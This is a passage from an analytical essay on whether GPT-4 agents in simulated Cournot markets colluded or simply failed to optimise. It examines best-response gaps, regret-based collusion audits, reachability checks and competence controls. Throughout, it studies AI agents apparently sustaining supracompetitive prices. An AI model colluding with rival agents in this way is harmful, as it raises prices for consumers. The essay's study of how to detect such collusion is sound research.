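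Making the investment and output decisions equally difficult is harder. The experimenter could first stop reporting unit costs, so that an agent has to infer the effect of its investment from its profit, which also depends on its rival. The experimenter could then let a simple trial-and-error algorithm make both decisions, and adjust the market until the algorithm takes about as long to get within 10% of the best investment as to get within 10% of the best output. This would remove the most obvious imbalance, though the two decisions might still not be equally hard for a language model.

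The same algorithm could serve as a benchmark, together with fixed rules such as "always invest the maximum" and "repeat the last investment". Matching these rules would be little evidence that an agent optimises well. An agent that clearly beat all of them and still made only 75 units would be much harder to dismiss as a poor optimiser.

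## Measuring the production decisions against a best response

The price rose because output was low, not because of GPT-4's investments, which also provide little evidence about whether it could optimise. Deshpande and Jacobson report no comparison between each output and the most profitable one available at the time, although their profit formula is enough to make one.

### The best-response gap

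The *best-response gap* is the one-period profit an agent gives up by not playing its best response. Suppose the rival in the two-firm market makes R units and the firm itself makes q units and invests fully. One more unit adds 300R/(R + q)² to the firm's revenue and 0.50 to its costs. Profit peaks where the two are equal, so

best response = √(600R) − R.

If both firms make 90 units, each earns 90. A firm's best response to the other's 90 units is to make about 142, which would lower the price from 1.67 to 1.29 but raise the firm's profit to 97.6. The gap is 7.6, or 8.5% of its current profit.

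| Output of each firm | Profit of each | Best response | Profit from best response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 67.50 | 149.6 | 67.90 | 0.40 |
| 120 | 75.00 | 148.3 | 76.67 | 1.67 |
| 90 | 90.00 | 142.4 | 97.62 | 7.62 |
| 75 | 97.50 | 137.1 | 110.37 | 12.87 |

Judging roughly from average prices, the gap is close to zero in some of the nine two-firm runs and large in others. If both firms produced the same steady output, a price of 1.10 implies a gap of about 0.3 per period, and a price of 1.80 implies a gap of about 9.7, which is a tenth of the firm's profit.

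The best response falls only from 150 to 137 units as the rival's output halves from 150 to 75. A firm that made 150 units in every period would come within 0.4 of the highest available profit in every row of the table, and GPT-4's prompt contained the number 150. A small gap between an agent's output and the best response would therefore be poor evidence of skill, for the same reason that full investment was. But difficulty in tracking the best response can't explain a large gap, because the agents started close to it and moved away.

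### A mistake in one period, a sensible choice in many

Now suppose, as in the earlier example with 25 units, that the rival would answer any increase in output by returning to its Nash output forever, here 150 units. A firm that leaves 90 units gains 7.62 once and then earns 60 instead of 90 in every later period. With a discount factor of δ, staying at 90 pays if

7.62 ≤ 30 × δ / (1 − δ),

which holds for any δ above about 0.20. If both firms make 120 units, the threshold is only 0.10. The punishment need not even be permanent. If the rival went back to 90 after a single period at 150, restraint would still pay for any δ above about 0.25.

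The gap is 7.62 whether or not the threat of retaliation is real. Knowing how patient the agents are doesn't help much either, since even a very impatient firm would hold back production if it expected retaliation. How to interpret the gap depends almost entirely on what the rival would do next, which the gap doesn't measure.

### When mistakes are cheap

The gap shows the strength of an agent's market incentive to correct itself. Here is what a firm earns at different outputs when its rival produces 150 units.

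| Output | Profit | Loss compared with 150 units |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 47.50 | 20.8% |
| 90 | 52.50 | 12.5% |
| 120 | 58.33 | 2.8% |
| 150 | 60.00 | none |
| 180 | 58.64 | 2.3% |
| 210 | 55.00 | 8.3% |

A firm that produces a fifth less than its best response loses less than 3% of its profit. Profit is flat near its peak, and the loss grows roughly with the square of the error.

The economist Glenn Harrison raised this problem for laboratory experiments in 1989. Bidders in first-price auctions had departed from the bids that theory predicted, but he argued that they lost so little expected income that the experiments were weak evidence against the theory. The same caution applies to language models, because an output 20% below the best response looks like a large deviation but reduces profit very little.

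Small losses are also hard to notice. A firm making 120 units forgoes 1.67 per period, and its profit changes by as much whenever its rival's output moves by about 3.4 units. Suppose the rival's output varies around 150 with a standard deviation of 10. A firm that compared its average profits at 120 and at 150 units would need about 70 periods at each before the difference reached two standard errors. For 90 against 150 units, it would need about four. Weak feedback could thus easily leave an agent at 120 for most of a 300-period run, but it is a poor explanation for one that stays at 75 or 90. (This assumes that the rival's output varies independently. If both firms change output in the same periods, the comparison can mislead them for much longer. An agent that worked out the demand curve would not need to make it at all.)

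Economists' standard model for errors of this kind is *quantal response*, in which an agent may choose any option but chooses less profitable options less often. In the most common version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(profit/T), where a higher T means more error. With T = 5 and a rival producing 150 units, a firm would choose 120 units about 72% as often as 150, and 90 units about 22% as often.

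Such a model fits GPT-4 badly, however. As the table shows, making 60 units too many costs less than making 60 too few, so the model's errors should tend towards overproduction. If the firm chooses among multiples of 30 up to 300, its average output is about 157 units. GPT-4's output was too low in all nine runs. If this was a mistake, it had a systematic cause, such as a wrong lesson from early experiments or a fixed belief that producing less is more profitable.

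Systematic errors can persist. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies sellers who estimate demand from their own prices alone, as if they had no competitors. Three simulated runs with the same settings ended near the competitive price, near the collusive price, and somewhere in between. When such sellers explore less over time, the prices they settle on depend on chance events earlier in the run. Sellers who include their rivals' prices learn the true demand and earn more than those who don't. The wide spread of GPT-4's average prices, from 1.10 to over 1.80, would be consistent with a similar error. The agents saw total output but may not have used it. One could check by stating the rival's output in the prompt. If prices then fell, that would suggest the agents had been ignoring their rival.

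### Regret

A single period can be unrepresentative, so it makes sense to add up the gap over a whole run. If two firms each make 90 units for 300 periods, each forgoes about 2,290 in total. Computer scientists call this kind of measure *regret*. It compares what an agent earned with what it would have earned from some alternative, given the same moves by its rivals. They usually report it as an average per period.

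Versions of regret differ in the alternatives they allow. *External regret* allows only one fixed choice for the whole run. *Calibrated regret*, also called swap regret, allows a separate replacement for each choice, for example "make 142 whenever you made 90, and 137 whenever you made 75". For an agent that chose outputs q₁, q₂, … over T periods against rival outputs R₁, R₂, …, it is

max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [profit(σ(qₜ), Rₜ) − profit(qₜ, Rₜ)],

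where σ is the rule that assigns a replacement to each output.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) uses calibrated regret in the audit described earlier, and gives an example of why external regret is too lenient. Two sellers have costs of 0.10 and 0.20, and their equilibrium prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both goods at 0.50 or less, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. No single price would have earned seller 1 more than this mix, so its external regret is not positive. But its calibrated regret is positive, because it would have earned more by charging 0.60 every time it charged 0.66.

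The difference matters more in some cases than in others. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) reports simulations in which standard algorithms with no external regret reached competitive prices, but proves that having no external regret is compatible with arbitrarily high prices. In the two-firm Cournot market, the choice of measure barely matters, because the best response is always close to 140 or 150. For a firm that matches its rival at 90 units half the time and at 75 the other half, both measures come to about 10.2 per period.

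A regulator cannot see what a seller would have sold at prices it never charged. Hartline and colleagues solve this by having the seller draw its prices at random from a recorded distribution. If the seller had a 1% chance of charging a price, the regulator multiplies the sales at that price by 100, which gives the right estimate on average. The regulator then computes regret for every cost the seller might plausibly have, takes the lowest regret, adds a margin for error and compares the result with a threshold.

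This takes a great deal of data. With ten price levels up to 1, each tried at least 1% of the time, a regret threshold of 0.05 and 95% confidence, their formula requires almost 7 billion periods to guarantee an accurate verdict. That is a worst-case bound, and far fewer may be enough. In a simulated market, the experimenter knows the profit function and can calculate regret directly from the record, so none of this is necessary.

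*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) notes that estimated regret is too high when the same periods are used both to choose the replacements and to score them. A language model can choose any quantity, so many of its quantities may occur only once in a run. The best replacement for such a quantity is the best response to what the rival produced in that one period, which the agent could not have known in advance. The remedy is to choose the replacements on one half of the data and score them on the other.

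### What a failed audit means

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) made the audit easier for honest sellers to pass. A seller no longer has to try every price. For a price it never charges, the regulator assumes the highest sales compatible with the data, and the seller passes if its regret is low even then. The paper also simulated two learning algorithms that mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the 0.50 and 0.55 of the best equilibrium for the sellers. For the seller with a cost of 0.10, estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, a regulator who found a cost of 0.30 plausible would pass this seller.

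High regret is harder to interpret, because colluding firms and incompetent ones both fail the audit. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that good algorithms are easy to get, so a seller has no sound business reason to use one that does not optimise. That may satisfy a regulator, but it leaves open whether GPT-4 produced so little because it was colluding or because it failed to optimise.

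To separate the two explanations, the comparison has to include the rival's reaction. *Policy regret* does this by comparing what the agent earned with what it would have earned under a different policy, given its rivals' responses to the change. Take the firm at 90 units again, whose ordinary regret is 7.62 however its rival would react. If the rival would stay at 90, switching to 142 would earn the firm 7.62 more in every period, so its policy regret is also 7.62. If the rival would return to 150 for good, the switch would soon leave the firm earning about 60 per period instead of 90, so its policy regret is zero.

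(Hartline, Long and Zhang regard algorithms that minimise policy regret as a problem for this very reason, since they can settle on outcomes in which firms do not best respond in each round.)

### Best responses to a strategy

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, made this kind of comparison for pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error. Each algorithm chose among 15 prices and remembered both firms' last prices, so its strategy set a price for each of the 225 possible pairs of remembered prices. After training, the researchers held the rival's strategy fixed and calculated the best possible strategy against it, taking into account how the rival would react to every price. They call the share of payoff an algorithm lost by not playing this best strategy the *Q-loss*.

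Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the average loss was mostly below 0.5% and never above 1.2%. In the experiment studied most closely, both algorithms played exact best responses to each other in about half of 1,000 sessions, and the average loss was 0.2%. Profits in that experiment were about 85% of the way from the one-period equilibrium level to the monopoly level. The algorithms did less well in situations that did not arise in normal play, but the average loss over all 225 situations was still under 2%.

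These figures are much better evidence against error than anything available for GPT-4. An algorithm can have a large best-response gap and almost no Q-loss, as one would expect from genuine collusion. Flat payoffs call for some caution here too, because a strategy can have a small loss without being close to the best one. But a small loss does mean that the algorithm's owner has little to gain from replacing it.

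Language models have no such list to read. GPT-4's choice depended on the full market record and its own notes, and could differ between two identical requests. An experimenter could only estimate its strategy, either by recording its responses to many altered market records or by forcing one firm to deviate during a run.

### High prices with neither threats nor mistakes

Ruling out error does not establish collusion, because high prices can have other causes. Deshpande and Jacobson write that high prices must come either from an inability to optimise or from an understanding that restraint pays and that rivals may punish deviations. The result mentioned earlier from *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, is a counterexample.

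In a small example, two sellers have no costs, and a buyer who will pay up to 1 buys from the cheaper one. Seller B charges either 1.00 or 0.49 at random, with equal probability, ignoring seller A's price. Seller A uses a no-regret learning algorithm. If A charges 0.99, it sells half the time and earns 0.495 on average. If it undercuts both of B's prices by charging 0.48, it always sells but earns only 0.48. A therefore learns to charge 0.99. B sells whenever it charges 0.49 and earns about 0.245 on average. The buyer pays 0.74 on average, in a market where competition should drive the price close to zero.

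B cannot be threatening A, because B's prices do not depend on what A does. A is just best responding. B could earn far more in any single round by charging 0.98, but if it did so regularly, A would learn to undercut it and the high prices would disappear. B could do somewhat better than in this example by mixing more prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if A's algorithm has no calibrated regret, there is a fixed mix of prices for B such that neither seller could gain by switching to any other algorithm. Even if B's strategy is not especially clever, high prices follow as long as B earns at least what it would from pricing at random.

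Whether B makes a mistake thus depends on whether it is choosing prices round by round, which it does poorly, or choosing an algorithm, which it does well. Hartline and colleagues point out that B would fail their audit, and that two sellers who both have no calibrated regret cannot sustain supracompetitive prices. This is a good defence of the audit, but we still cannot infer a threat from the absence of a mistake.

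If something similar explains GPT-4's low output, one of the two firms should be close to its best response while the other holds back, so it would help to report the gap for each firm separately. The published profits are evidence against the simplest version, in which one firm commits to a fixed output and its rival best responds. The first firm would earn 59.2 by committing to 120 units and 59.3 by committing to 180. The most it could earn is its Nash profit of 60, by committing to the Nash output of 150. Profits were above 60 in most of GPT-4's runs. Where both firms earned more than 60 at fairly steady outputs, neither can have been best responding to the other.

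## Testing whether equilibrium can be reached from the observed states

Deshpande and Jacobson's second check tested whether play would return to equilibrium if every firm began to optimise. In some markets, firms that all play best responses never reach the Nash equilibrium, and instead circle around it or move away from it. If GPT-4's agents were in such a market, we could learn little about them from their distance from equilibrium.

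### The check and its results

The check has five steps:

1. Take the outputs of all firms in one period of a run.
2. Replace every language model with a best responder, a program that knows the profit function and makes the most profitable output given what its rivals make.
3. Let the best responders update their outputs again and again.
4. Count the iterations until output is within 1% of the Nash level.
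5. Repeat this for every other period.

In the two-firm market, play reached equilibrium from every observed state, in 3 iterations on average. In the five-firm market it did so from every state within 6 iterations.

Deshpande and Jacobson conclude that the agents were always in a "convergence zone" and so stayed away from equilibrium by choice. For the five-firm market, they treat how easily the agents could return to equilibrium as further evidence of intentional collusion rather than "optimization difficulties".

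This does not follow, because the best responders replace GPT-4 in step 2, and the rest of the check describes how they behave. They may be able to reach equilibrium from the observed states even if GPT-4 is not avoiding it and has only failed to optimise.

The check also switches all the firms to best responses at once, which no agent can do alone. If only one firm in the two-firm market switches and its rival stays at 75 units, the switching firm settles at 137 units. The price is then 1.41, still well above the Nash price of 1.

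### With two firms, almost any behaviour passes

A firm's best response to a rival that makes R units is √(600R) − R. The same formula can be written as

best response = 150 − (√R − √150)².

The best response is therefore never above 150, and any shortfall is the square of a number that is usually small. The best response's slope is zero at equilibrium, so a small change in the rival's output hardly affects it. If both firms start at 75 units, their outputs go to 137.1, then 149.7, then 150.0. Near equilibrium, the shortfall after each step is about the square of the previous shortfall divided by 600.

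This speed is a known property of the game, which has the same equations as a lottery contest. In a lottery contest, agents spend money to win a prize, and each agent's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. Firms in the Cournot market likewise split a fixed revenue in proportion to their output. Ghosh and Goldberg (2023), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests*, prove that two agents with equal costs converge extremely fast when they take turns best-responding. Once they are close to equilibrium, each move roughly doubles the number of correct digits.

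From any pair of outputs between 48 and 309 units, both firms come within 1% of equilibrium in at most two simultaneous updates. Two programs that picked outputs between 50 and 300 at random would therefore pass the check in every period, as would two firms in a real cartel or two firms that had misread an early experiment. The two-firm result depends on the demand curve and the costs, not on GPT-4's decisions.

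The check does rule out market dynamics that could keep even perfect optimisers from ever reaching equilibrium. Ghosh and Goldberg give an example of such dynamics with two agents, one of whom has 6.25 times the other's cost. The low-cost agent expands so much that the high-cost agent's best response is to stop. The low-cost agent then cuts back to a token amount, the high-cost agent returns, and the cycle repeats. (The token amount is an assumption, since there is no exact best response to a rival that makes nothing.)

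Puu showed in 1991 that the equilibrium of a duopoly with this demand curve becomes unstable once one firm's unit cost is more than about 5.8 times the other's. The reason is that a small deviation passes from one firm to the other and back, and each best response rescales it. For unit costs c₁ and c₂, the full round multiplies the deviation by

−(c₁ − c₂)² / (4c₁c₂).

This number exceeds 1 in absolute value when the cost ratio is above 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83. Ghosh and Goldberg report that their simulations converged at every ratio below 6.25, so the two results disagree slightly about ratios between 5.83 and 6.25. In GPT-4's two-firm market, a firm that invests nothing has a unit cost of 1 and one that invests fully has a unit cost of 0.50. The ratio therefore can't exceed 2, so there was no risk of the trap in that market.

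### With five firms, the updating order matters

In step 3, the best responders could update all at once or one after another. Deshpande and Jacobson do not state in their text which order they used. Play converges either way with two firms, but with five, whether it converges depends on the order.

The calculation below, which is not in their paper, uses their demand curve and unit costs and assumes that every firm keeps investing fully. The best response of a firm with unit cost w is then √(1000R/w) − R, where R is the combined output of its four rivals.

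Suppose each firm makes 80% of its Nash output, so the total is 800 units instead of 1,000. This is within the range of GPT-4's runs, where total output was about 11% to 24% below Nash. Each firm, taking its rivals' output as given, does best by adding about 94 units. If all five do this at once, they add 472 units, although the total was only 200 below Nash. The total rises to 1,272, and every firm has now made too much. They all cut back together, the smallest firm stops producing, and the total drops to about 610.

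If the firms take turns, the largest firm goes first and adds its 94 units. The second firm then faces a smaller gap and adds 68, the third adds 39, and the fourth adds 17. The smallest firm cuts its output slightly because the market is now slightly oversupplied.

| Round | Total output, all at once | Total output, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 800 | 800 |
| 1 | 1,272 | 1,015 |
| 2 | 610 | 1,008 |
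| 3 | 1,444 | 1,003 |
| 4 | 366 | 1,000 |

After four rounds of taking turns, every firm is within 1% of its own Nash output.

The simultaneous process moves away from equilibrium even when it starts close to it. From 99% of Nash, total output goes from 990 to 1,015 and then to 978. The *leading eigenvalue*, the factor by which a small deviation is multiplied each period in the direction where it grows fastest, is about −1.44. The firms overshoot because it is negative, and each overshoot is larger than the last because its size is above 1.

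The swings eventually stop growing because no firm can produce a negative quantity. Total output then alternates between a low of roughly 260 to 310 units and a high of roughly 1,460 to 1,510 units, and the average price is about twice the Nash price. None of these firms is colluding. Each one plays a best response to its rivals' output in the last period, and its only mistake is expecting them to repeat it.

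Given these numbers, it would be very surprising if the reported result came from simultaneous updating. The result is just what one would expect if the firms took turns, or if they moved only part of the way to their best response each time.

The evidence is mixed on whether Deshpande and Jacobson had firms update simultaneously or in turn. Elsewhere in their paper, a best-response agent reacts to its rivals' output in the previous period, so five such agents in one market would all move at once. But the iteration counts fit taking turns better. In the two-firm market, two simultaneous updates are enough from almost any state GPT-4 produced, while the reported average is 3. If the firms take turns, starting from 75 units each, three moves bring both to within 1% of equilibrium (137.1, 149.7, 150.0). A simultaneous process would also give 3 if the program ran one more iteration to confirm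 that output had stopped changing. Only the simulation code would settle this. There is no good reason to call the five-firm result wrong, but it means little unless the update order is known.

### Why taking turns helps

The instability comes much more from the number of firms than from the differences between them. *Stability of the Cournot Process* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2002) recounts that Theocharis showed in 1960 that simultaneous best responses do not converge in a market with linear demand, constant unit costs and more than two firms. Output oscillates around the equilibrium forever with three firms, and the oscillations grow with four or more.

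The demand curve in GPT-4's market tolerates one more firm than that. For n firms with equal costs, the leading eigenvalues are as follows.

| Number of firms | Linear demand: −(n − 1)/2 | GPT-4's market: −(n − 2)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −1 |
| 5 | −2 | −1.5 |

Five equal firms would thus have an eigenvalue of −1.5, and the five unequal firms in Deshpande and Jacobson's market have one of −1.44.

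Taking turns helps in a *potential game*, where a single function falls whenever one firm switches to its best response while the others stay put. (Most of the literature uses a function that rises, but the idea is the same.) If the firms move one at a time, each switch lowers the function, so they cannot go round in circles. If they all move at once, each firm's switch would have lowered the function on its own, but together the switches can overshoot the minimum, so the function may not fall.

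Ewerhart showed in 2017 that lottery contests with equal costs have such a function. Ghosh and Goldberg use a version of it to study three or more equal agents when one randomly chosen agent moves at each step. With high probability, play comes close to equilibrium in a number of steps that grows only slightly faster than the number of agents.

Their proof does not extend to unequal costs, where even two agents can cycle. But in the five-firm market, a function of this kind exists near the equilibrium. Each firm there responds only to its rivals' total output, and it offsets less than half of any change in that total. This guarantees that small deviations die out when the firms take turns, in any order. It does not guarantee convergence from states far from the equilibrium, although the example that starts at 80% of Nash did converge.

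Firms can reach equilibrium without strictly taking turns. In earlier work, Huck and colleagues proved that simultaneous best responses converge in the linear market if each firm has some fixed chance of having to keep its old output in any period, because there is then always a chance that only one firm moves. Simultaneous updating is also stable close to the equilibrium of the five-firm market, as long as every firm moves less than about 82% of the way to its best response.

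A small change to the best responders, unrelated to GPT-4, can turn a clean pass into a complete failure. The check therefore does not measure the agents' behaviour.

### People in a market that should have been unstable

Real decision-makers may not best-respond at all. Huck and colleagues tested this with 48 participants in groups of four, each running a firm for 40 periods. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to produce. In equilibrium, each firm produces 19.8 units, or 79.2 in total.

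The experimenters made best responses easy to find by giving each participant a profit calculator with a button that showed the most profitable output for any guess about the other firms' total. In one treatment, participants could change their output in every period. Theory predicts growing swings in this treatment, until total output alternates between 0 and 198 units. In the other treatment, each participant had a one-in-three chance per period of having to keep the previous output, which should make the market stable.

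The two treatments hardly differed. Over the last 35 periods, total output averaged 82.8 in the supposedly unstable market and 84.3 in the stable one. Fluctuations shrank over time in both. (Nor did the participants collude. A cartel would have made 49.5 units.)

Participants moved all the way to the best response in only about 5% of their adjustments, and in about a fifth to a quarter of cases they moved away from it. The data fit a mixture of best responses and copying the average output of the other firms. Copying stabilises the market, and the mixture is stable as long as best responses have a weight below 80%. Huck and colleagues estimated that weight at about 57% in the supposedly unstable treatment. With that weight, simulated play came within 1% of equilibrium in 6.5 periods on average.

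Other experiments are less reassuring. Huck and colleagues discuss a study of two-firm markets by Cox and Walker in which, as theory predicts, participants converged to the equilibrium when best responses were stable and almost never came near it when they were not. Rassenti and co-authors studied markets with five firms and unequal costs, which resemble GPT-4's five-firm market more closely, and found that total output converged but individual firms' outputs did not. A reachability check could therefore give different results for total output and for each firm's output, so it should report both.

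We should therefore be careful about using best-response dynamics to predict what particular agents will do. Huck and colleagues' participants settled near an equilibrium that best responders could not have reached, while the GPT-4 agents stayed away from one that best responders reach easily. The obvious explanation is that both groups were following some other process, but for GPT-4 that process could have been a collusive strategy, a poor learning rule or something else.

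### Learners that do not know the profit function

The best responders in the check are given the demand curve and their rivals' output, whereas GPT-4 had only the record of past periods and its own notes. The check therefore shows whether an optimiser with that information would reach the equilibrium, but not whether an agent that has to learn from outcomes would.

The two firms in the market could be very simple learners that each change their output by 5 units every period. If a firm's profit rose, it continues in the same direction, and if its profit fell, it reverses. Both start at the equilibrium. In the first period, firm A happens to cut its output and firm B happens to raise it.

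| Period | Output of A | Output of B | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 145 | 155 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| 2 | 150 | 160 | 55.2 | 59.8 |
| 3 | 145 | 155 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| 4 | 140 | 150 | 59.8 | 65.2 |
| 18 | 70 | 80 | 90.0 | 105.0 |

In period 2, both firms' profits fall, so both start cutting output. From then on, they cut together, and each firm's profit rises with every cut. By period 18, the price has reached 2, and the firms have moved from the equilibrium to spurious collusion. Neither firm has a plan or knows that the other exists. Firm A could earn about 106 instead of 90 by making 139 units, but its rule never tries an output so far from its current one.

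These learners would pass the reachability check, because best responders starting from 70 and 80 units come within 1% of the equilibrium in two rounds. By Deshpande and Jacobson's reasoning, the low output would count as a deliberate choice.

GPT-4 had more information, since its market record was enough to infer the demand curve and the rival's output. An agent that used this information well could therefore have reached the equilibrium. Sellers who use their information poorly can end up with almost any outcome, as Wu and Zeevi's simulations of sellers who ignore their competitors showed.

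Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, varied what participants in Cournot markets could see. Some participants imitated successful behaviour when they had the information to do so, which made the markets more competitive.

The runs may also be too short for agents to reach equilibrium. In the earlier example with a noisy rival, a firm that only compared average profits needed about 140 periods to distinguish the profit from producing 120 units from the profit from producing 150, and Deshpande and Jacobson's runs lasted 300 periods. An agent that learns by trial and error may therefore need much longer to reach equilibrium from a state where a best responder would need 3 iterations.

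### When memory changes what can be learned

The learners discussed so far have almost no memory. *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2023) studies more capable learners, which estimate the long-run value of their actions without knowing their profit function. They base each choice on a *state variable*, a summary of what has happened in the market. Possnig shows that their long-run behaviour corresponds to the stable rest points of a differential equation. They have a positive chance of learning any equilibrium that is stable in this sense, and they do not learn unstable ones.

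What counts as stable depends on the state variable. If the algorithms use only last period's price as the state, stability depends on the slope of the one-period best response. Possnig calls an equilibrium that meets this slope condition *statically stable*. The reachability check examines a similar condition.

With a richer state variable, the one-period Nash equilibrium can become dynamically unstable. Possnig constructs a state variable with two states. In one state the firms produce little, and in the other they punish each other by producing a lot. If a small increase in output makes a change of state sufficiently more likely, the learners never settle on the Nash equilibrium, even though it is statically stable. They have a positive probability of learning the collusive equilibrium instead. In a simulation, learners that started close to the Nash equilibrium moved towards the collusive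 one.

This is the best theoretical case for Deshpande and Jacobson's interpretation. An agent with memory can leave an equilibrium that memoryless best responders would return to, because it has learned to reward and punish. GPT-4 had access to the entire market record, so in principle it could have done something similar. But the two simple learners above also left the same kind of equilibrium, without any punishment. Passing the reachability check is therefore compatible both with learned reward and punishment and with simple learning that involves no punishment.

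(Possnig's theorems concern reinforcement learning algorithms that adjust in ever smaller steps. GPT-4's weights did not change during the runs, so the results carry over only as an analogy.)

### A check that uses the agents' own information

A more useful check would replace the language models with learners that are no better informed. Each learner would receive only the market record up to the chosen period, then play for as many periods as GPT-4 had left in the run. None should be able to punish a rival by responding to its earlier behaviour. If prices still ended up high, genuine collusion could not be the reason.

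The choice of learners matters a lot, so the experimenter should use several of different quality. The best could estimate the demand curve from prices and total output, then play a best response to its rival's recent average output. A weaker one could ignore the rival and estimate how its profit depends on its own output. The rule that moves in steps of 5 could serve as a lower bound. Each should explore about as much as GPT-4 did, because how much they explore affects where they settle.

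The 1% tolerance would have to be dropped, because a firm in the two-firm market that makes 148.5 units instead of 150 loses less than 0.01 of profit per period, and no learner could detect that loss from noisy results. A fairer test would be whether the average price over the last 50 periods is within 5% of the Nash price.

If even the weaker learners reliably return to a price near 1 while GPT-4 stays at 1.80, the difficulty of learning in this market is an unlikely explanation for GPT-4's high price, although GPT-4 might still be a worse learner than all of them. If instead the weaker learners drift to 1.50 or 2 on their own, we can explain GPT-4's prices without assuming strategy.

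The check should also start from the equilibrium, because GPT-4's agents had the Nash output in their prompt and moved away from it. We would learn more from testing whether learners with the same information also move away, how soon and in which direction, than from testing whether best responders would return.

It would also help to replace one firm at a time. If a learner replaces one GPT-4 agent and expands, its profit shows whether expansion was worthwhile against the remaining agent. That agent may expand too, which would be a first sign of retaliation, or carry on as before.

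None of these replacements tests whether GPT-4 itself can find the equilibrium. That test requires keeping GPT-4 in the market against an opponent it cannot collude with, such as a best responder.

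## Testing competence with other opponents and other models

A *competence control* runs the same agent in a setting where collusion is impossible. If the agent finds the most profitable choice there, its restraint towards other agents is less likely to come from a general inability to optimise. If it fails, it may be making the same mistake everywhere.

### Kindness or confusion

Economists faced this problem first, in experiments with human participants. In a public-goods experiment, each member of a group divides some money between a private account and a group account. Money in the group account benefits everyone, but a participant who cares only about their own earnings does best by contributing nothing. People contribute anyway, either because they are generous or because they misunderstand the incentives.

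Andreoni (1995) separated deliberate cooperation from confusion by paying some participants according to how their earnings ranked within the group. Under this rule the group cannot gain from cooperation, so any remaining contributions probably come from confusion. On average about three quarters of the participants cooperated, and Andreoni judged that about half of these were confused. Houser and Kurzban (2002) replaced the other group members with computers that followed a preset schedule, and told participants so. They also attributed about half of the cooperation to confusion.

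Both designs measure confusion by how much cooperation remains in a control where cooperating is pointless. They subtract this from the cooperation in the original game and count the rest as deliberate. This assumes that the control is as confusing as the original game.

### GPT-4 against rivals that cannot collude

Deshpande and Jacobson ran two such controls in the two-firm market. In the first, the rival always made 150 units and invested 15. In the second, the rival chose its best response to the language model's output in the previous period. Restraint does not increase the agent's profit against either rival. An agent that settles below 150 units against the best responder earns less than the Nash profit of 60.

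GPT-4 and GPT-4o played each control three times. GPT-4 Turbo played only the first, three times, and was then dropped because it converged less often than GPT-4. The first control ended after 150 periods, or earlier if the model's decisions had not changed for more than 10 periods in a row. The second lasted 300 periods. A run of the second control counted as a success if the middle 80% of the values in the last 100 periods lay within 10% of the Nash level.

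| Model | Reached Nash against the fixed rival | Average number of periods | Output reached Nash against the best responder | Average prices against the best responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 of 3 | 30 | 3 of 3 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.01 |
| GPT-4o | 2 of 3 | 67 | 2 of 3 | 0.85, 1.01, 0.97 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1 of 3 | 63 | not run | not run |

If a firm steadily makes q units against a best responder, the price ends up at √(150/q). GPT-4's prices therefore imply that it made about 147 to 150 units against this opponent, whereas it averaged between about 83 and 136 units against a copy of itself. Andreoni's subtraction would attribute almost none of GPT-4's restraint to confusion.

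The controls rule out a fixed tendency in GPT-4 to produce little. The wording of the prompt cannot have caused the low output by itself either, since the controls used the same template. In the one large failure, the price of 0.85 means that GPT-4o was making about 207 units, which was too many.

### How hard the controls were

GPT-4 succeeded in all three of its runs, but with so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 29% to 100%. Its lead over GPT-4 Turbo, which succeeded in one of three, could also be luck. If the four successes had fallen at random among the six runs, GPT-4 would have had a one in five chance of getting three of them.

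We can be more confident that GPT-4 behaves differently towards different opponents. All nine runs between two GPT-4 agents had average prices of about 1.10 or more, and all three runs against the best responder were at 1.01 or less. If the opponent made no difference, the best-responder runs would have the three lowest prices out of twelve only once in 220 times. But we don't know how reliably GPT-4 optimises against any of these opponents.

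The prompt also contained the answer, since its starting values of 150 units and 20% investment are optimal against both rivals. GPT-4 did not just repeat these numbers, since Deshpande and Jacobson show a run in which it tries various outputs before settling. But returning to a number already in the prompt is much easier than finding it. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo failed the control even with these values in the prompt, so it is not trivial. A better version would start the agent at 80 units in some runs and at 220 in others.

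The more serious problem is that both rivals barely change their output. The best responder makes 148 units when the language model makes 120, and still makes 137 when the model makes 75. In practice, the two controls are equivalent. Against a rival this steady, any change in an agent's profit comes almost entirely from its own decision, so its experiments give it an accurate picture of how its output affects its profit.

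A rule that takes no account of its rival can reproduce GPT-4's whole pattern, competitive against the fixed opponents and supracompetitive against itself. The simple learners from the reachability section, which adjust their output in steps of 5 units, do this. Against a rival fixed at 150 units, such a learner keeps cycling through 145, 150 and 155, and the average price is 1.00. It does the same against the best responder, so it would pass both controls. Yet two copies of it drifted down to 70 and 80 units and a price of 2.

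GPT-4 is obviously not this rule, but the example shows that the subtraction fails when the control removes the source of confusion along with the opportunity to collude. Two agents that learn at the same time can mislead each other in ways that a rival with fixed behaviour cannot.

### Rivals that learn or only seem to

One remedy is to record one firm's outputs from a run between two GPT-4 agents and play them back, period by period, to a fresh GPT-4 agent. The recorded rival's output varies as it did in the original run, but the rival cannot retaliate, so the agent does best by choosing its best response in each period, which is about 137 to 150 units for recorded outputs between 75 and 150. If GPT-4 raised its output to that range, that would be evidence that it can optimise in a realistically variable market. If it stayed at 80 units, its restraint would not depend on any real threat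 of retaliation.

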